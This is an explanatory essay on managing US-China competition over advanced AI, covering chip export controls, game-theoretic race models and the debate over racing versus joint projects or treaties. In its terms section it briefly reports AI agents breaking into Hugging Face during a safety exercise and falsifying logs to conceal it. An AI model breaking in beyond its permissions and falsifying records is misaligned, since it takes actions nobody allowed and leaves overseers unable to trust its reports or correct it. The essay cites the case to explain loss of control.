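# Proposals for managing international competition over advanced AI, from racing to a "CERN for AI", and why they are hard to evaluate

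## What states are competing over and what has been proposed

States, and the companies they host, are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States and China are the main rivals. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how to handle this competition. Some want their own side to win, some want states to build the technology together, some want treaties that cap it, and some want the rivals to agree to slow down. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and what might come after it.

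### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. A single system that could stand in for a competent lawyer, programmer and chemist would qualify, but a chess program would not. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the possible gap to the one between us and frogs or fieldmice. The US government now uses the term much more loosely. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an export rule of November 2026 uses "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" to mean advanced AI chips.

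Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here. The date matters to governments partly because of a possible feedback loop. AI systems already help write the software for their successors, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

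Compute means both the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they supply. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia for compute in 2025, carrying suitcases full of training data to about 300 servers they had rented there.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. For instance, an AI system that could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher might let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear force before the rival could use it. Whether AI could provide such an advantage is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

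Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. VOA reports that in 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. It would be loss of control if agents behaved this way and nobody could shut them down.

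Two older terms, "arms race" and "security dilemma", come from the study of war. In an arms race, each rival builds up because the other does, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, and both end up worse off. For example, if a country builds an AI-run missile shield purely for protection, its neighbour has reason to fear a strike it could not retaliate against, and arms in turn. Writers on AI also use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on each competitor to move faster and spend less on safety because others may get there first.

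### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies have the most advanced AI models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware.

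China has more contenders than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. These include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

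Other countries trail the United States and China. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scores about 135. Alibaba's best model from April 2025 scores 139, and OpenAI's o3, from the same month, scores 147.

On the same index, with data to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates for 2026 fall within that range. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average since January, but that figure covers open-weight models in general, while CAISI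 tested a single Chinese one. By the autumn, 80,000 Hours estimated a lag of six and a half months for the best Chinese models across dozens of tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a similar lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, but only on cybersecurity tasks.

The gap looks much smaller in percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026) gives a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who in October put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. His figure is based on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Yet Kimi's 47 points in November are 28% below Claude's 65. New American models had come out in between,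 and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, which set Chinese models back slightly, but much of the difference probably comes from the tests. When the best models all score above 80 out of 100, the leader's score cannot be much higher than the others. A lag of roughly half a year is the safer summary. The "up to nine months" in Tom's Hardware is a guess about the effect of new American restrictions.

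China's half-year lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which alone should put China about 13 months behind, according to an estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. Much of the difference between the expected and actual lag comes from distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, though several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it.

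### How chip export controls work

The United States competes mainly through export licensing. A company that wants to sell a listed chip abroad must apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse. The bureau first imposed China-wide licensing on advanced chips in October 2022 and closed some loopholes a year later, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Other controls cover what is needed to make AI chips. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China, and since December 2024 American rules have barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Partly as a result, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000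 Hours.

The United States has also loosened some export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range chip, and its equivalents. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, exporters had to certify, among other things, that American buyers had enough supply, and to accept third-party testing in the United States. Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

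Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. They bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the limits, and smugglers brought in better chips. The largest channel was rental, since the rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting time in Malaysian or Singaporean data centres on the Nvidia chips they could not buy. The bureau's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to ship to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is based (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). It did not cover rentals, because the chips belong to someone else.

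The rule that the bureau issued on 16 November 2026 directly targets the rental of computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies from China, or from some 20 other states, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that serve such companies must identify their end users, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because of the risk of diversion, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Within weeks, Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it lacked chips, but one company's delay is too little evidence to show how much the rule will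 harm China.

### Three contests under one name

People use "the AI race" to mean at least three different things, one of which is companies competing for customers. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and businesses can cut costs by running them instead of paying an American provider, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* points out. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

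States also compete for economic and military strength. Having the best model does not decide who wins, since a country might gain more from using adequate AI in every factory and army unit than from using a brilliant system in a few laboratories. Chinese companies, short of high-end chips, have focused on dozens of open models built on what DW (2026) calls "good enough" technology.

The third contest is to reach superintelligence first, and the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage applies mainly to this contest. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear committed to such a race.

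People often use evidence from one contest to argue about another. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not afford to slow development with excessive regulation. Qian rebuts many such claims in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot make up for missing chips. She argues that American anxiety about China draws on Chinese strengths that have little to do with frontier models. She may separate the contests a little too sharply, because revenue from customers pays for the chips that train the next model. Still, a cheap and popular Chinese model is poor evidence that China is about to build superintelligence.

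### Four families of proposals

Some proposals call for a state to win the race by supporting its own developers, removing regulation that hinders them and keeping chips from its rivals. They assume that the safest outcome is for that state to develop advanced AI first. Examples include the White House's AI plan, named "Winning the Race", and the 2024 commission's programme.

Other proposals would pool development, so that several states build advanced AI in an institution they fund and govern together. Many are called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The label can mean a shared research centre or a laboratory to help a region catch up. It can also mean a joint project, a single multinational effort meant to lead in building the most advanced AI or to be the only one allowed to build it. In some versions the members are bridge powers, technologically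 able states other than the United States and China.

Limit-and-inspect proposals would let states and private developers keep building AI, but would cap development or ban superintelligence, with inspectors checking compliance. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so under these proposals inspectors would tend to count chips instead.

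The fourth approach is for rivals to keep their separate projects but agree to slow them down together. A country can also slow down alone, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay quoted by Qian that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about dangerous AI incidents, which is far less than an agreement on pace.

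The families overlap. Amodei wants tight chip controls so that American companies have room to slow down, which uses a policy favoured by the first family to serve the aims of the fourth. A joint project with a monopoly would need inspectors to find anyone building advanced AI outside it.

To compare proposals this different, a reader needs the same six facts about each:

- Who takes part? A laboratory that includes China and one meant to outrun China are different projects, even if both call themselves a CERN.
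- What do the members build, and what do they forbid?
- What happens to projects outside? A new public laboratory does not by itself slow Anthropic or DeepSeek.
- How do the parties check compliance? This is the problem of verification, and it has to be good enough to catch breakout, a party's sudden or secret departure from the agreement in order to gain the forbidden capability first.
- Who pays, above all for the compute?
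- What would happen without it? If China would race to superintelligence whatever the United States did, American restraint might hand China the lead. If China is mostly following, an American sprint could start the race it was meant to win.

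## What mathematical models of a technology race show

Whether American restraint would calm China or give it the lead depends partly on incentives, which researchers study with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models can show which assumptions lead to careful development and which lead everyone to neglect safety, but they cannot predict what either government will do.

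### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later ones build on. In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

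For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The width of the capability range, μ, determines how much capability matters. When μ is large, a team usually cannot close a capability gap by skipping precautions, but when μ is small, the team that skips the most precautions tends to win.

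Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams then have no reason to choose differently from each other, so we can look for a single safety level, s, that no team would gain by abandoning alone (a Nash equilibrium). To test a value of s, suppose all teams choose it and then one team lowers its own level by a tiny amount ε.

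- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Either winner would succeed with probability of about s, so winning is worth s, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

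s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the temptation to cut corners stays the same. If enmity is halved to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose only 0.4.

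### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, a race is always safest when rivals don't know where they stand, although one might expect them to behave more sensibly if they did.

Suppose everyone can see everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore stay back only if s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the gap is at least e, the leader can take full precautions.

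If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 if that is lower. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team at the top of the range chooses 0.5, the same as it would if it did not know its own capability either, and every weaker team chooses less. Weak teams take more risk because they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

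For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Whether secrecy is better than openness therefore depends on the other conditions. Secrecy is safer when skill matters a lot and the teams are very hostile to each other. A reckless winner is then unlikely under secrecy, because a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. Under openness, one close rival is enough to make the leader reckless. When hostility is low, openness can be safer.

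Secrecy can also reverse the effect of extra teams. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, five teams who each know only their own capability run a 4.0% risk, slightly less than the 4.7% for two, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Still, fewer teams are safer in most cases, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also suggest joint projects and shared technology to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder building trust. The model provides a formal argument for pooling development, but it does not explain how rivals who distrust each other would come to merge.

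### Adding luck

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states. A state that is behind can now get lucky. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how reliably a lead turns into a win:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

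Here the lead is the difference between the two scores. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when m is 6 and more than 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the model becomes the same as the original.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to skip a safety test if doing so barely improves its chances of winning. The effect of openness also depends on how much luck matters. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6. Below that, openness does more good than harm, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard. As in the original model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

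In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for instance because both states run risky tests during the race. Both then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version may be closer to AI development than a race with a single dangerous launch at the end, because many companies test and release systems along the way.

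Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. In one, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when the Americans were close behind, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. In another, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. The cases fit the model, but there are only four, and South Africa's neighbours had many other reasons not to build a bomb.

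### Adding the option to wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. Over time, each state advances by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the top level can deploy without any danger, which gives states a reason to wait, but a rival may deploy first.

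In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold off, and above 20% the leader can too. An engineering improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore tempt both to deploy and raise the overall danger. Further improvements would reduce the danger again. When enmity is high, safety improvements are more likely to help from the start, because the rivals would have deployed anyway.

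The state that is behind can also be more dangerous than one that has drawn level. A laggard with no real chance gives up, but one that hates losing and has inferior technology that might still work may gamble. It would become more careful if it caught up. This matters for chip export controls, which are meant to keep China behind. In the model, a wider gap reduces the danger if the laggard drops out, but increases it if the laggard is still strong enough to gamble. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so we cannot use it to determine which case applies to a lag of half a year.

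In this model, as in the two earlier ones, reducing enmity never raises the risk. This is the most consistent result in this literature. The effects of openness, of a close race and even of better safety engineering depend on the circumstances.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In the models described so far, each side chooses a level of safety. Simpler models give each state two options, to accelerate or to hold back, and are used to study whether an agreement to hold back could last.

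*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one or the other of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

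Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. If both hold back, each can expect 6. With a shared cost of 1, the full set of payoffs is as follows, with the row country's payoff first:

| c = 1: prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

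Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| c = 3: stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Holding back is now better if the rival holds back, by 6 to 5, but accelerating is still better if the rival accelerates, by 3 to 1. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c and a stag hunt when it is smaller. With these numbers, the game changes from one to the other at a cost of 2.

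The two games call for different agreements. In the stag hunt, the only obstacle to restraint is each country's doubt about the other, so assurance can be enough. A country should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Inspections, shared data and visible restraint could raise its confidence above that level without threats.

In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence does not help, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still gains 1 by accelerating. An agreement needs enforcement to remove that gain. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 would turn the game into a stag hunt, and one of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalties would have to be twice as large. Rewards can also sustain an agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022)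 describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so both have reason to keep to it.

The two-thirds figure depends on the sizes of the invented payoffs, but the type of game depends only on their order. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) therefore advise against reading much into such numbers beyond their order. They say supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that view because they think racing would make rivals race too.

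Researchers also disagree about how to rank the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but it defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This definition leaves out the possibility of a disaster, so the pessimistic result follows almost immediately. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The United States and China could be in both games at once, on different issues.

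### When the game lasts, and when disaster is worse than defeat

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money until then. Holding back can then be stable even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that it earns more than accelerating does before AGI arrives. In the example with a shared cost of 1, holding back needs to earn only about 0.11 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but a full 1 more if the chance is 50%. A government that thinks AGI is close therefore has less reason to hold back. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds shared risks that build up over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

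In the RAND model, unusually, a country adds no further risk by accelerating once its rival has, so accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the risk depend on how careful the winner was, and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses has none.

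Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays little part. If the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other does not. With more uncertainty about who will win, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. When the states are unequal, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, much like the gambling laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

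Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their algebra supports the conclusion when costs are high enough, but a state that "pauses" in their model can still win the race safely, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to a ban. They also argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, citing opinion polls, open letters and government measures from 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence, because voters' worry does not show how much military advantage a government would give up.

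### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, each a country that acts as a single decision-maker. In reality, companies make many of the decisions, and governments face elections. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party may prefer a policy that helps it in four years to one that is better for the country in the long run. Most of the models also end when one player wins, although the loser might go on to build its own system, perhaps less carefully. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that two identical players learn about safety at a fixed rate, so neither can reduce the danger by spending more on research.

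The models also largely leave out verification. Abraham and colleagues show that two countries can sustain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. A hidden data centre would undermine the threat, and the model doesn't include inspections that could find one.

The models' inputs are also hard to measure. Counting chips gives a rough idea of capability, but Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what AI systems can do are often wrong. Enmity depends on how bad each government thinks it would be to live with a rival's victory, and the two governments may not know their own answer, let alone each other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify and suggest inferring it from how certain people sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb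 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests that nobody could yet tell how far extra effort would bring a bomb closer. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when they would have one. Historians can use these estimates to reconstruct how certain people were about the bomb, but superintelligence has no comparable quantity to look up.

The assumed risk of catastrophe has the largest effect on the results and the least evidence behind it. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They add that median estimates for human extinction are nearer 5%. At 15%, two evenly matched states would keep to a mutual pause only if a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If we put 5% into the same formulas, it would have to be at least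 2.9 times as bad. A government that considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good would therefore keep to such a pause if it believed the 15% figure and break it if it believed the 5%.

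## The American proposal to win the race, and the arguments against racing

Supporters of racing rarely deny that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many argue that a country can be careful only if it is well ahead, so the United States should build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024, in a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. Several of his critics accept most of his premises but conclude that a race would defeat its own purpose.

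### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

Aschenbrenner expected AGI as early as 2027, on assumptions that Kannegieter (2024) thought needed more scrutiny. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he first argues that a state with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, and might get through a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the one an American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost more than 3,000 tanks to the coalition's 31 in a ground war of 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles, and robot factories could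 build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

He also argues that China could catch up by making adequate chips at home, building power stations faster than the United States, and stealing algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies. More than two years later, the evidence is mixed. China still makes far less AI computing power than the United States, so he probably overestimated Chinese chipmaking. But Chinese companies have closed part of the gap through distillation, which doesn't require stealing a model.

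He thinks a lead matters for safety because a country that is barely ahead cannot slow down. He imagines the United States delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or moving much of its compute from making AI more capable to making sure people can control it. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country would have room to do this with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. At the end of 2026 China is roughly half a year behind, so a six-month delay would use up the whole American lead.

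Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that feared superintelligence would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the others to do the same. He would rather the United States and its allies build superintelligence first and then set rules for everyone else. He says they did this with nuclear weapons, when they offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. This precedent fits smaller countries better than China, whose position is closer to the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did, and the two rivals later worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

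In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that the government will have to run the effort, because company bosses should not have the equivalent of a nuclear button. He presents this mainly as a prediction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to treat AI as a security emergency, but commercial deals and looser export controls suggested otherwise.

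### What the American government has adopted

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission specified two measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies the Pentagon's top priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Private companies would therefore build AGI with public money, whereas the army ran the wartime Manhattan Project.

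The recommendation gave no budget, named no lead agency and set no safety standard. It also did not explain what the United States should do after building AGI, or how China might respond in the meantime. The commission endorsed the race Aschenbrenner wanted but did not include his plan for using the lead.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. It declares that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", which *Against racing to AGI* quotes as evidence that the idea has spread. But the race in the plan is largely about which country has the biggest AI industry and sets the world's technical standards. The plan calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it does not create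 a government project to reach AGI.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to speed up discovery in fields such as energy and materials, so it does not carry out the commission's recommendation. It still sounds closer to the commission's idea, because the order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy must link the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large scientific datasets, so that researchers can train scientific models on the data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The mission could make a later AGI programme easier, since it gives the government more computing power and closer ties with AI companies.

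In 2026 the president has described AI development as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his September claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. Its actions have been less consistent. It allowed some sales of powerful chips to China in January but restricted Chinese companies' access to rented ones in November.

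A distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) helps explain this record. A government can try to keep a general lead in technology without running a dedicated race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman considered this approach the dominant view in American politics, which still looks right at the end of 2026. The arguments against racing apply most strongly to the dedicated race, and someone could accept all of them and still support export controls or new data centres.

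### Whether the leader could stay ahead

The case for racing holds only if the first country to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race, the most obvious being that the United States might not come first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, in *Against racing to AGI*, that coming first might not bring a decisive advantage.

The leader in an AI race may need a large lead to defeat its rivals. Suppose AI improves through a series of levels, from 1 to 30. Supporters of racing tend to imagine one level at which AI can defeat everything below it, including AI from the level just before. But level 30 might defeat level 15 and still not defeat level 29. Rivals can keep the gap small by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. On a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means that a company can keep out the best-funded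 state hackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at two or three. Reaching four or five would take far longer than a few months.

Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that armies take a long time to turn such technologies into dominance. Slow progress in robotics could delay the robot factories that Aschenbrenner counts on. This weakens his Gulf War comparison, because the coalition in 1991 had already built its advanced weapons and trained people to use them. A country that had just reached superintelligence would have better designs but, at first, much the same army.

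The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one. A country three months ahead could get several levels further ahead before a rival stole anything useful. Superhuman hacking could also cripple an enemy's forces without the need to build new factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but argue that such rapid progress would make it harder for anyone to keep control of the AI, so it might not give any country the advantage. They lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly, which seems fair given how little anyone knows about how fast such an explosion would be.

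Aschenbrenner proposes to prevent theft by locking down the laboratories. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict surveillance and isolation from the internet might put off the best researchers, and that a project concentrated at a few secure sites would be an easier target for an attack. Secrecy may fail anyway, as it did when Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project.

### Whether a race would lead to war

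Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They use these assumptions, which make racing look necessary, to argue that a race could start a war.

If an American superintelligence could destroy China's nuclear missiles, or stop them in flight, China could no longer deter an attack. To prevent this, it would have to act before the system was finished. It might be able to do so without starting an all-out war. It could launch a cyberattack, or fire conventional missiles at data centres and chip factories, and hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy within a year might take that risk.

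According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only in one of three situations:

- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It hides how far it has got. This is unlikely to work, because a rival can watch data centres, power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
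- Its rivals think they can win. They might then prefer competing to attacking, but the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

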